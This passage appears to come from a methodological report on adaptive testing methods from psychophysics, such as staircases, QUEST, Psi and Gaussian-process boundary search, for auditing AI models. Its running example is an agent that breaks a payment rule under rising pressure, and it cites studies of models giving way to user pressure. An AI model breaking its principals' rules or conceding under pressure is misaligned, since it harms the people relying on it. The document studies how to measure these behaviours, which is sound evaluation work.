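A staircase drifts toward the level where a step up and a step down are equally likely. With the simple rule, the model refuses half the time at that level. To find a different point, the auditor can require several refusals in a row before she steps down. If she requires two, she steps down from a level with refusal probability *p* with probability *p*², and she steps up if the model answers. The two steps are equally likely when *p*² = 0.5, so *p* is about 0.707. If she requires three, *p*³ = 0.5 and *p* is about 0.794.

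| Rule | Step down after | Step up after | Balance | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-up one-down | 1 refusal | 1 answer | *p* = 0.5 | 50% |
| One-up two-down | 2 refusals in a row | any answer | *p*² = 0.5 | 70.7% |
| One-up three-down | 3 refusals in a row | any answer | *p*³ = 0.5 | 79.4% |
| One-up four-down | 4 refusals in a row | any answer | *p*⁴ = 0.5 | 84.1% |
| Two-up one-down | any refusal | 2 answers in a row | (1 − *p*)² = 0.5 | 29.3% |

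The last rule is useful when the behavior is harmful. The invoice auditor may care more about the pressure at which the agent breaks the payment rule in 29% of runs than the pressure at which it does so in half. To find the 29% point, she would lower the pressure one step after any violation and raise it one step after two compliant runs in a row.

Unequal steps let her target other violation rates, which Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, calls the weighted up-down method. If she moves up one level after a compliant run and down three after a violation, the steps balance where 3*p* = 1 − *p*, at a violation rate of 25%. Very low targets are impractical on her 13-level scale because a target of 10% would require downward steps nine times as long as the upward ones.

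### Step sizes and PEST

An auditor wastes queries on the way to the threshold if her steps are too small, and many of her queries land far to either side of it if the steps are too large. Treutwein cites an early analysis that found the best fixed step to be between 0.5 and 2.4 standard deviations of the underlying curve, assuming a cumulative Gaussian. For a logistic curve with a slope of 1, that is roughly one to four levels.

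Another option is to start with large steps and shrink them. In the Robbins–Monro procedure, the step size is proportional to 1/*n* on the *n*th query, and the levels converge to the target for any strictly increasing curve. According to Levitt, a first step twice the best size lowers efficiency by 25%, while one half the best size lowers it by almost 100%, so an auditor who is unsure should start large. Levitt's simpler alternative is to halve the step once, after the third run of moves in the same direction. On a list of 13 messages, no step can be smaller than one level unless the auditor writes new messages in between.

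PEST (Parameter Estimation by Sequential Testing) changes both how long the auditor stays at a level and how far she moves. Treutwein explains that she repeats a level while the number of refusals stays close to what the target predicts. For a target of 75%, PEST's inventors suggested a tolerance of one response. If the model answers the first two queries, she moves up, because zero refusals is more than one below the expected 1.5. If it refuses every query, she moves down after the fifth, because five is more than one above the expected 3.75.

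PEST halves the step at every reversal. The second step in one direction is the same size as the first. The third is double the second, unless a doubling came just before the last reversal, and from the fourth onward each step is double the one before. The procedure stops when the step falls below a size chosen in advance, and it reports the last level. Because the steps can grow again, PEST recovers quickly from a bad starting point. Treutwein notes that its rules for choosing levels are heuristics that its inventors tested empirically, without a proof.

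### Interleaved staircases

A human listener may notice the pattern in a staircase and anticipate the next tone. Psychophysicists therefore run two or more staircases at once and choose at random which one supplies the next trial. A model that starts each run in a fresh session cannot anticipate trials this way, but interleaving staircases has other uses in an audit.

Running staircases in parallel makes adaptive testing much faster. If the invoice auditor writes 20 wordings of her scale and gives each its own staircase of 20 four-hour runs, she can launch 20 runs at a time and finish all 400 in 80 hours. She also gets 20 thresholds, and she can see from their spread how much the wording matters.

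When the auditor has to ask her questions within one long conversation, interleaving can also reveal carry-over, the effect of earlier responses on later ones. Levitt's method uses two identical staircases, taking the next query from one after every positive response and from the other after every negative response. Without carry-over, the two thresholds should agree within sampling error. The difference between them measures how far carry-over shifts the threshold, in the units of the auditor's scale. For one listener detecting a faint tone, Levitt's data imply a difference of roughly 1 decibel at the 50% point.

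### Dichotomous Optimistic Search

Dichotomous Optimistic Search, or DOS, returns to binary search and adds a rule for how often to repeat each level. Audiffren (2021), in *Dichotomous Optimistic Search to Quantify Human Perception*, designed it for a continuous scale and a fixed number of queries *T*. The auditor starts in the middle and repeats that level until one of two things happens:

- The observed rate differs from the target by more than a confidence bound, which narrows as the repeats add up. The auditor can then be confident about which side of the level the threshold is on.
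- The number of repeats passes *T*/(ln *T* · ln ln *T*). For *T* = 400 this limit is about 37, so she visits at least ten levels.

In both cases she uses the observed rate to choose a half, then moves to the middle of it. A level that reaches the limit is a good candidate for the threshold, because many repeats could not separate its rate from the target. At the end she reports the most recent level that reached the limit, or the last level she tried if none did.

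DOS assumes that the curve is smooth near the threshold. With levels scaled from 0 to 1, there must be constants *ν* and *ρ* < 1 such that at any level within 2^(−*h*) of the threshold, the probability differs from the target by at most *νρ*^*h*. Each halving of the distance multiplies this bound by *ρ*. All the usual psychometric functions satisfy this condition, and the auditor does not need to know the constants. A curve that jumps past the target does not satisfy it, because no level has a probability close to the target.

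Audiffren proves that the average difference between the target and the true rate at the reported level is at most

(3 + *ν*) √((ln *T*)² ln ln *T* / *T*).

This bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*T* and holds however close *ρ* is to 1. At *T* = 400, however, it exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. Even if *ν* were close to zero, the auditor would need nearly 400,000 queries for the bound to guarantee an average error of at most 10 percentage points. The proof shows that DOS converges, but only simulations can show how well it works in a small audit. Audiffren and Bresciani (2022), in *Model Based or Model Free?*, simulated 50 to 200 trials and found that DOS and the staircase did best overall, ahead of three Bayesian methods.

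DOS would help the invoice auditor less because her scale has only 13 levels. After about four halvings she would have no new midpoint to try, and she would have used at most about 150 runs. DOS suits scales that can be finely divided, such as document length or payment size. Audiffren's *Zooming Optimistic Optimization Method to solve the Threshold Estimation Problem* presents a successor that moves between levels more quickly and is also meant for small budgets.

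### What the rules need and what they leave unmeasured

None of these rules requires the auditor to know the shape of the curve, but the levels must be in the right order and the curve must cross the target once, without turning down again at high pressure. For example, a one-up three-down staircase can't converge if the model never refuses more than 75% of the time, because the curve never reaches the staircase's target.

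Levitt considers only one assumption essential, that the curve rises over the range where the queries fall. If the threshold drifts during the test, the staircase follows it, and the successive reversals show the drift. Treutwein calls stationarity a minimum requirement for all adaptive methods. This stricter view seems safer for an audit, because an average of reversals from before and after a change in the model may describe neither version.

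A staircase's simplicity is an advantage when an audit is small. The auditor can write down the whole rule before the first query, and anyone with the record can check that she followed it. She also gives up little precision. Levitt estimates that a well-designed staircase comes within about 30% of the precision of placing every query exactly at the target.

A staircase concentrates the auditor's queries around the threshold, where they provide little information about the slope or the lapse rate. She can estimate the slope by interleaving two staircases. Levitt calculated that, for a cumulative Gaussian, if one staircase settles at 15.9% and the other at 84.1%, their queries provide about 70% of the maximum information about both the threshold and the slope.

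Treutwein suggests catch trials for the guess and lapse rates. These are queries far below and far above the threshold, mixed in at random. The invoice auditor could set aside 20 runs at level 1 and 20 at level 13. These runs would expose a large problem, such as an agent that ignores the payment rule a third of the time without any pressure, but not a small one. If none of the 20 runs at level 1 breaks the rule, the true violation rate there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

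## Choosing each query by expected information

An auditor can use all the previous answers to choose the next query level, whereas a staircase uses only the last few. She assigns a probability to each possible threshold, as in probabilistic bisection, and calculates how much a query at each level would reduce her uncertainty on average. Then she runs the query with the largest average reduction. This average is the expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026).

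### Calculating the gain

Uncertainty here means entropy. If the possible thresholds have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

Let *H*(*t*) be the entropy of the threshold before the query and *H*(*t* | *y*) the average entropy that remains after the answer *y*. The expected information gain is *H*(*t*) − *H*(*t* | *y*). There is an easier way to calculate it, because the joint uncertainty about threshold and answer does not depend on which of them the auditor learns first:

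*H*(*t*) + *H*(*y* | *t*) = *H*(*y*) + *H*(*t* | *y*).

Rearranging this gives

expected information gain = *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* | *t*).

The expected information gain from a query is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the auditor knew the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at level 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its entropy is 2 bits. The model answers yes with probability 0.9 at or above its threshold and 0.1 below it. If the auditor queries level 2, the probability of a yes is 0.9 for thresholds 1 and 2 and 0.1 for thresholds 3 and 4. The average is 0.5, so the entropy of the predicted answer is 1 bit. If she knew the threshold, the answer would still have an entropy of 0.47 bits, because the model gives the less likely answer 10% of the time. The query's expected information about the threshold is the difference, 0.53 bits.

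| Level queried | Probability of yes | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the threshold were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Level 4 yields nothing because every possible threshold predicts the same 90% chance of a yes there.

She queries level 2 and gets a yes. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the probabilities of thresholds 1 and 2 by 0.9 and those of thresholds 3 and 4 by 0.1, then rescales them to add up to 1. The new probabilities are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and their entropy is 1.47 bits. Repeating the calculation gives expected gains of 0.53 bits at level 1, 0.21 at level 2, 0.12 at level 3 and none at level 4, so she queries level 1 next. If she gets a no, the probability of threshold 2 rises to 75%.

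In this example the answers are equally noisy at every level, so the best query is always the one whose answer is closest to 50/50. Probabilistic bisection would choose the same levels. On a realistic curve, answers are noisier near the threshold, and the second term of the formula matters more. Suppose one of the invoice auditor's messages is so confusing that the agent pays half the time whatever its threshold is. The answer has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but it would have the same entropy if she knew the threshold, so the expected gain is zero. An auditor who always chose the query with the least predictable answer would waste queries on that message.

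If all thresholds across the invoice auditor's 13 levels are equally likely and the curve is logistic with a slope of 1, her initial uncertainty is 3.7 bits. A first query at level 7 has an expected yield of 0.64 bits, compared with 0.16 at level 13. Once she knows the threshold to within a standard deviation of half a level, even the best query yields only about 0.04 bits, so choosing queries well helps most at the start of an audit.

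### From QUEST to QUEST+

Psychophysicists developed several methods of this kind for human observers. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, starts with a probability distribution for the threshold (the prior) and updates it after each answer. According to *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, it places the next trial at the current estimate of the threshold. This is simpler than calculating the expected information gain at every level, and it works because the most informative queries are usually near the threshold.

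QUEST requires the experimenter to fix the slope in advance. In *A novel computational approach to pain perception modelling within a Bayesian framework*, researchers used two 40-trial QUEST runs to find the electrical stimulus that each participant would detect 75% of the time. They then fitted a curve to each participant's answers and read off the intensities for 25%, 50% and 75% detection. They set the slope to 3.5 and the guess and lapse parameters to 0.01 for everyone, so these settings, rather than the participants' answers, determined the ratios between the three intensities. An auditor who fixes the slope can report a threshold but has not measured how abruptly the behavior sets in. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* warns that a wrong slope can also bias the threshold.

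The Psi method, published by Kontsevich and Tyler in 1999, estimates the slope as well. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, set out its steps, which for an audit would be:

1. List the possible curves, each with its own threshold and slope, and give each one a probability.
2. For each level, average over the curves to predict how likely a yes is.
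3. Use Bayes' rule to work out what the probabilities of the curves would be after a yes and after a no, and calculate the entropy in each case.
4. Average the two entropies, weighted by the chance of each answer, and query the level where this average is lowest.
5. Update the probabilities with the actual answer and return to step 2.

Minimizing the expected entropy is the same as maximizing the expected information gain, because the entropy before the query is the same for every level. The calculation is small by today's standards. The simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* used 79 thresholds and 12 slopes, or 948 possible curves. Barthelmé and Mamassian looked for faster algorithms because a person is waiting for the next trial, but the calculation time hardly matters when each query is a four-hour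 agent run.

Psi minimizes expected entropy only one query ahead. The ideal procedure would minimize the expected entropy at the end of the experiment, but Barthelmé and Mamassian call that computationally intractable. They also describe a variant for experimenters who need only one quantity, such as the threshold. It chooses the query expected to provide the most information about the threshold, and uses trials to learn about the slope only when that helps estimate the threshold.

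The number of queries needed depends heavily on what is being estimated. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* reports that estimating the threshold takes about 30 trials, while estimating the slope with comparable accuracy takes about 500. If the invoice agent required similar numbers, 400 runs would be plenty to estimate thresholds for several sets of messages but too few to estimate one slope well.

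Psi can also work in batches, which an auditor needs when runs are slow. In simulations and experiments with human observers, Tanner, Hill and colleagues (2005) found that choosing trials in blocks did not harm a similar method if there were enough trials in total.

### Lapses and other answers

As METR's time horizons showed, lapses can badly mislead a method that assumes there are none. Suppose the invoice agent obeys the payment rule once at level 13, the highest pressure. With a slope of 1 and a lapse rate of zero, this single answer multiplies the odds of a threshold at level 10 rather than level 7 by about 19. If the auditor allows for a lapse rate of 2%, the factor is only 3, because a lapse could make the agent obey at level 13 with either threshold.

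The auditor usually does not know the lapse rate, but if she adds it to Psi's list of unknowns, the method may use queries at the top of the scale just to measure lapses. Psi-marginal, which Prins introduced in 2013, avoids this by treating the lapse rate as a nuisance parameter. The Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* describes how the experimenter can mark each of the curve's four parameters as a target, a nuisance or a fixed value. The software sums the probabilities over all values of the nuisance parameters before calculating the expected entropy, a step that *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* also uses in its simulations. A query at the top of the scale then counts as useful only if knowing more about lapses would improve the estimate of the threshold or slope.

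If the auditor wants to know how often a chatbot answers the most dangerous requests, she can make *l* the parameter of interest and the threshold a nuisance parameter. The same software would then choose mostly extreme levels.

Watson's QUEST+ (2017) generalizes the approach to more parameters, more stimulus dimensions and more than two kinds of answer. The invoice agent, for example, might pay, hold the payment or ask a colleague. An answer with three possible outcomes can carry up to 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes or no, and the formula for the expected gain stays the same. Each additional parameter requires a prior and lengthens the list of possible curves. Free software is available, but *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations in visual discrimination* counted fewer than 10 published empirical studies that reported QUEST+ results. Only one of them compared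 it with another method. That study found that QUEST+ agreed well with a staircase, was quick and gave more repeatable results.

*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) addresses a further difficulty, an observer's general readiness to say yes. In a yes-or-no test, a person who says yes to everything seems to have very sharp hearing. Experimenters therefore often ask which of two intervals contained the tone. But a two-interval test needs about 4 to 16 times as many trials for the same precision, because the standard deviation of yes-or-no threshold estimates is only 25% to 50% as large.

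Lesmes and colleagues keep the yes-or-no test and estimate the observer's bias along with the threshold. They define sensitivity at level *x* as

*d*′(*x*) = *z*(*p*(*x*)) − *z*(*p*(0)),

where *p*(0) is the rate of yes answers when there is no signal and *z* converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The sensitivity threshold is the level at which *d*′ equals 1. In simulations and with human observers, about 25 trials located it with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.15 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.4 in intensity. The results agreed closely with those of a fixed design.

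This definition could help an auditor compare two chatbots when one refuses more in general. *d*′ reaches 1 where a chatbot refuses 17% of questions if it refuses 2.5% of harmless ones, but where it refuses 77% if it refuses 40% of harmless ones. The sensitivity threshold indicates how well a chatbot distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones, while the ordinary 50% threshold also depends on its general tendency to refuse. The auditor may need both thresholds, because users experience the refusals whatever their cause.

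### Networks that choose the queries

Recomputing the gain after each answer is slow when the model of the observer is complicated. Amortized design does this work in advance by training a neural network on many simulated experiments to pick good queries. The trained network then proposes each query almost instantly. Training can reward the information gained over a whole series of queries, so the network can also plan further ahead than Psi does.

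In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a network that both chooses the queries and estimates the parameters. Its reward after each answer is the increase in the probability it assigns to the true parameter values, which the researchers know because they simulated the observer. The user can specify which parameters to target without retraining the network.

One test of ALINE used simulated observers with an unknown threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. When the goal was to estimate the threshold and slope, ALINE was about as accurate as QUEST+ and Psi-marginal, and it placed its queries near the estimated threshold. When the goal was to estimate the guess and lapse rates, ALINE and Psi-marginal did much better than QUEST+, which still chose queries mainly to estimate the threshold and slope. ALINE instead placed its queries at the extremes of the scale, where a surprising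 answer is most likely to be a guess or a lapse.

ALINE was ten times faster than the older methods but no more accurate than Psi-marginal, so planning ahead seems to add little when the auditor varies only one thing. The speed helps in a laboratory where a participant is waiting, but it matters little to the invoice auditor. Huang and colleagues also note that ALINE must be retrained for a different prior and may be less accurate when real answers differ substantially from the simulated training data.

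A newer system, IMBUE, uses data from earlier experiments. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave it the answers of five earlier simulated participants and then had it measure a new one in 30 queries. When the earlier participants were similar to the new one, IMBUE estimated the threshold and slope better than ALINE, QUEST+ and Psi-marginal from the second query on. Its advantage was largest in the first few queries and narrowed toward the end. Without earlier participants, all four methods did about equally well.

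An auditor who tests successive checkpoints could likewise treat earlier checkpoints as earlier participants, but the new checkpoint may behave differently. IMBUE's filter compares each set of earlier data with the answers so far and drops data that seem inconsistent. When the earlier participants were unrelated to the new one, IMBUE did about as well as the methods without extra data. But Zhao and colleagues found the filter less reliable in the first few queries, when borrowed data have the most influence. If a training run has changed how the agent responds to pressure, the first queries on the new checkpoint should therefore cover a wide range of levels, whatever the earlier results suggest.

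### When the assumed curve is wrong

These methods save queries partly by assuming a shape for the curve. *Fitting the psychometric function* observes that researchers have rarely checked such assumptions.

Audiffren and Bresciani tested what happens when the assumptions fail. They simulated five procedures: Psi, QUEST+, a staircase, Dichotomous Optimistic Search (DOS) and a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that assumes nearby levels have similar response rates. Psi assumed a cumulative Gaussian curve and QUEST+ a Weibull curve. The true curves had four shapes, each in a steep and a flat version:

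- The logistic and Weibull curves are the usual S-shapes.
- The beta curve rises quickly at both ends of the scale and slowly in the middle. In its steep version, the 50% point is at about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The Hölder curve consists of two power functions that meet at a point.

The yes-or-no setting had a guess rate of 0 and a target of 50%, while the forced-choice setting had a guess rate of 0.5 and a target of 70.7%. The lapse rate was 2% in both. Each procedure had 50, 100 or 200 trials, and the researchers repeated every simulation 100 times.

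They used three measures of error. "Accuracy" is the average difference between the estimated and true thresholds, which statisticians call bias. The "sweat factor" is the spread of the estimates across repetitions. "Regret" is the average distance between the target probability and the true probability at the estimated threshold. If an estimate is supposed to be the 50% point but the true rate there is 60%, the regret is 0.10. These are the averages for the yes-or-no setting, with lower values being better:

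| Procedure | Bias, 50 trials | Bias, 200 trials | Spread, 50 trials | Spread, 200 trials | Regret, 50 trials | Regret, 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.102 | 0.053 | 0.095* | 0.053 |
| Staircase | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| Gaussian process | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.065 |
| QUEST+ | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.150 | 0.073 | 0.158 | 0.087 |
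| Psi | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.152 | 0.141 |

*The published value is 0.95, presumably a misprint for 0.095, since regret cannot exceed 0.5 when the target is 50%.

Psi's results are the most worrying for an auditor. With 200 trials, it had the smallest spread of the five procedures and by far the largest bias. Going from 50 to 200 trials cut the spread by almost two thirds but left the bias unchanged, so the estimates clustered more tightly around a wrong value. That bias, 0.119, would be about 1.4 levels on the invoice auditor's scale, and she would see only a narrow interval, with no sign that it was in the wrong place.

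Results varied widely between the curves, which the average does not show. On the logistic curve in the yes-or-no setting, Psi did as well as DOS and the Gaussian process and had lower regret than the staircase at 100 and 200 trials. It did much worse than the model-free procedures on the beta curve, and on the Hölder curve at 100 and 200 trials. QUEST+ was less sensitive to the curve's shape but needed more trials, because it also had to estimate the lapse rate. Even on the Weibull curve, where its assumption about the shape was correct, it had the highest regret in the yes-or-no setting. But in the forced-choice setting, it had the smallest bias on both the Weibull and logistic curves.

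The model-based methods did about as well as the model-free ones when their assumptions were right and worse when they were wrong. Audiffren and Bresciani recommend a staircase or DOS for finding a threshold when little is known about the curve. Audiffren devised DOS, and the study used recommended settings for the other procedures without tuning them to each curve, which may have put the model-based methods at a disadvantage. Good prior knowledge can also reverse the ranking. Their paper cites earlier work in which a Gaussian process diagnosed noise-induced hearing loss with 30 tones, while ordinary tests use hundreds. Audiologists had already studied that kind of hearing loss extensively, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how agents respond to pressure.

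A bias can survive any number of queries. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 10% of runs at level 4 and 50% at level 5, but doesn't reach 90% until level 12. A symmetric curve through the 10% and 90% points has its middle at level 8, three levels too high. More runs at levels 4 and 12 would only make the auditor more certain of this wrong estimate, but runs at level 8 would reveal the mistake. If the true rate there is 70%, she can expect about 28 violations in 40 runs, and a true rate of 50% would produce at least that many only about 1% of the time. Testing the estimated threshold directly therefore takes few runs and is a useful safeguard for any model-based method.

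### When the interface gives more than a yes or no

If the interface returns the probability of an answer as well as the answer itself, one query can replace hundreds that return only the answer. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" in one word, and the probability of "yes" is 12% at level 5 and 73% at level 8. If the curve is logistic, with no guesses or lapses, the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal *b*(*x* − *t*). They are −2 and 1 here, so two queries are enough to show that the slope *b* is 1 and the threshold *t* is level 7.

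Probabilities can reduce hundreds of queries to one or two for a single wording, but they can save much less when the auditor wants the average threshold over many wordings. Take the earlier example, in which each wording has a slope of 2 and the thresholds of different wordings have a standard deviation of 2 levels. With one yes-or-no answer for each of 400 wordings, all at the best level, the auditor could estimate the average threshold with a standard error of about 0.14 levels. With a probability for each wording and a known slope, she would need about 220 queries to do as well. The saving is less than half because most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the differences between wordings.

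Many companies do not show these probabilities. *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that commercial providers increasingly hide them. A later version of the same paper, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* by Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), explains how to get some of this information back. Some interfaces let the user add a number, called a logit bias, to the score of a chosen word before the model selects its answer. If the model always selects the word with the higher score, adding

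−ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

to the score of "yes" makes it answer "yes" exactly when its original probability of "yes" was at least *c*. To test whether that probability is at least 80%, for example, the auditor subtracts 1.39 from the score.

These answers have no sampling noise, so ordinary binary search works. Five queries narrow the hidden probability to a range about 3 percentage points wide. Estimating it by counting sampled answers would take about 1,000 queries for a standard error of half that width. An auditor can also keep *c* fixed and vary the stimulus level. With *c* at 10%, four queries would find the level on a 13-level scale at which a given wording passes a 10% chance of "yes", a probability so low that a staircase can hardly target it.

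Plaud and colleagues used only one query per question because they wanted to measure calibration across a whole set of questions, not find the exact probability for each. Calibration is how well a model's probabilities match the frequency with which it is right. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false versions of questions from two standard test sets, BoolQ and MMLU. They could see the hidden probabilities but used them only to check the results. Binary search needed about four or five queries per question to estimate the calibration error as accurately as their method did with one. They also used single queries to fit a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and got over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities.

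Without the probabilities, an audit still needs more questions to improve its estimate by the same factor. According to the paper's analysis, reducing the mean squared error of the calibration estimate tenfold takes about 32 times as many questions with full access to the probabilities, and about 316 times as many with one threshold query per question. The method also requires an interface that accepts a logit bias, which not all do, and answers that consist of one of two designated words.

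That last condition excludes most agents. If a model reasons at length before it answers, the probability of its final word depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run. That probability may be close to 0 or 1 in every run, even if the model pays the invoice in half of them. The invoice auditor could ask the model for a one-word answer on whether it would pay, but this would measure its stated choice, which may differ from what it does when it has a payment tool.

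### What researchers have tried on language models

No published audit appears to have used QUEST, Psi or QUEST+ on a deployed language model. The evidence that these methods need fewer trials comes from simulations and human observers, while studies of language models have mostly used fixed designs.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a classical threshold experiment. The researchers showed models patterns at fixed contrast levels, ten times each, and asked whether the patterns were visible. They fitted a psychometric function for each pattern size and prompt and took the 50% point as the threshold. A method such as Psi could have chosen the contrast levels instead, and would be easy to try here because contrast is a physical scale and each query is cheap.

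Studies of how models respond to pressure usually increase it in a fixed order. In *PropensityBench* (2025), an agent receives 12 messages of strictly increasing pressure, for example about deadlines, money or its own survival. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested how seven models respond when a user disputes their answers. The user applies pressure at three strengths in turn, and the conversation ends when the model concedes, refuses or moves to a third answer. The model's answers therefore determine when to stop, but never which strength comes next, so the procedure is only partly adaptive. The first of the paper's two experiments took about 23,000 conversations, or about 3,300 per model, although it covered many questions and kinds of pressure and was not designed to find a single threshold.

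In an ascending series within one conversation, each message follows all the weaker ones, so a model that gives way at the third strength may be responding to the message or to the repetition. *Correction or Manipulation?* therefore also presented each strength in its own one-turn conversation for a quarter of the questions. An auditor using Psi would need the one-turn format, because Psi has to be free to jump between strengths.

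*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fixed the number of trials in advance and checked whether it was large enough. The researchers resampled an earlier dataset from ten models, with 60 simulated participants per model. The largest design they considered would have reduced the standard errors by a median of only 0.5% of the parameter values. This is good evidence that they had enough data, but it does not show how few trials they needed.

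Other researchers have used probabilities to get more from each query. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures how much a line of pressure changes the log-odds of an answer, and averages over both orders of the answer options so that a preference for one position cancels out. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the probability of a model's original true-or-false answer through repeated challenges. If that probability fell from 95% to 60%, the model would still give the same answer, so a record of only whether the answer changed would show no effect. Neither study searches for the level of pressure at which a model changes its answer, but an adaptive audit could use the same measurements.

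Researchers could test the adaptive methods on existing data, without new queries. A dataset with many repeated answers at each level, such as the contrast data, already provides a good estimate of the threshold. Software could run Psi or a staircase on this dataset, drawing a recorded answer each time the method selects a level, and count how many answers each method needs to get close to that estimate. Because the answers come from a real model, the test would include irregularities that simulated observers lack.

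## Failure boundaries in more than one dimension

Suppose an auditor is testing a model that answers questions about long documents. Each document contains the right answer once, along with distractors, passages that resemble the answer but are wrong. She has ten levels of length, from 10,000 to 100,000 words, and ten levels of distractors, from none to 18. The probability that the model fails at length level *x* and distractor level *z* is

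*F*(*x* + *z* − 12),

where *F* is the logistic function. For some of the combinations, this gives:

| Length | No distractors | 6 distractors | 12 distractors | 18 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | <0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 40,000 words | 0.1% | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| 70,000 words | 2% | 27% | 88% | 99% |
| 100,000 words | 27% | 88% | 99% | >99.9% |

The failure rate never exceeds 27% if she varies only the length and uses no distractors, or varies only the number of distractors and uses the shortest documents. A staircase on either scale would reach the highest level without finding a 50% point, although the model nearly always fails when both levels are high. The 50% boundary is a line from 20,000 words with 18 distractors to 100,000 words with two.

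### Why a grid fails

Testing every combination takes too many queries as dimensions are added. With two dimensions and 100 combinations, 400 queries allow four per combination, and the standard error for each is up to 25 percentage points. If the auditor also varies the answer's position in the document and the distractors' similarity to the answer, with ten levels of each, the number of combinations rises to 10,000. Her 400 queries would then cover 4% of them, once each. Testing every combination 100 times would take a million queries.

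Staircases reduce the number of queries, but not enough when there are four dimensions. If the auditor runs one staircase of 25 queries along the length scale for each combination of the other features, she needs 250 queries with two dimensions and 25,000 with four. In four dimensions, the boundary can cross the length scale up to 1,000 times, once for each combination of the other three features. She can't test every part of it with 400 queries, whatever procedure she uses, so she has to infer most of the boundary from queries elsewhere.

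### Gaussian processes

To make that inference she needs a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts how the audited model would answer inputs she has not tried. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which works as follows:

1. Every input has a hidden score. The standard normal distribution converts the score to a probability of failure, so a score of 0 means 50%, a score of 1 means 84% and a score of −1 means 16%.
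2. Before any queries, the scores are uncertain, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the scores of two inputs are correlated. A common kernel makes the correlation exp(−*d*²/(2*ℓ*²)), where *d* is the distance between the inputs and *ℓ* is the length scale. At a distance of one length scale the correlation is 0.61, and at three it is 0.01.
3. Each answer changes the estimated score at that input, and at other inputs in proportion to their correlation with it.
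4. The result is a prediction *μ* and an uncertainty *σ* for the score of every possible input.

Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the predicted failure rate is 50% everywhere. The auditor runs one query and the model fails. The predicted failure rate rises to 67% at that input, 60% one length scale away, and 52% two length scales away. It stays at 50% three length scales away. With many yes-or-no answers, the hidden scores have no exact formula, so the software approximates them.

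The surrogate assumes that similar inputs lead to similar behavior. It does not assume a particular curve, such as a logistic, but its length scale determines how quickly its predictions can change as the input changes. If a model suddenly fails on documents longer than it can read at once, a surrogate with a long length scale will predict a gradual decline instead of a sharp drop.

### Querying near the boundary

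Level-set estimation uses the surrogate to find the boundary. It calculates the probability that each input's failure rate is above the target, then queries the model on inputs whose side of the boundary is unclear.

The simplest rule is to query the input whose side of the boundary is least certain, but this can lead the auditor to keep querying the same area. Suppose the target is a failure rate of 50%, which corresponds to a score of 0. Input A has a predicted score of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while input B has a predicted score of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. The chance of putting A on the wrong side is 50%, compared with 31% for B, so the rule selects A. But the auditor already knows that A is very close to the boundary, so more queries there will add little.

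The straddle rule avoids this by rewarding uncertainty about the score itself. As Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, explain, it queries the input with the highest value of

−|*μ* − *γ*| + 1.96*σ*,

where *γ* is the target score. Here the value is about 0.2 for A and 1.46 for B, so the rule chooses B.

A search for the worst input would instead soon move to 100,000 words and 18 distractors and stay there, because the model nearly always fails on such documents. The auditor would have a striking example of failure, but she still wouldn't know whether the model can handle a 50,000-word document with four distractors. To answer questions like that, she needs queries along the whole boundary.

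### One ordered dimension and free context

In *Adaptive nonparametric psychophysics*, Owen, Browder and colleagues (2021) applied level-set estimation to perception. They distinguish an intensity dimension, such as the loudness of a tone, from context dimensions, such as its pitch. Detection should never become less likely as intensity rises, but context can have any smooth effect. To enforce the rule about intensity, their software draws many possible surfaces from the Gaussian process and discards those that fall as intensity rises.

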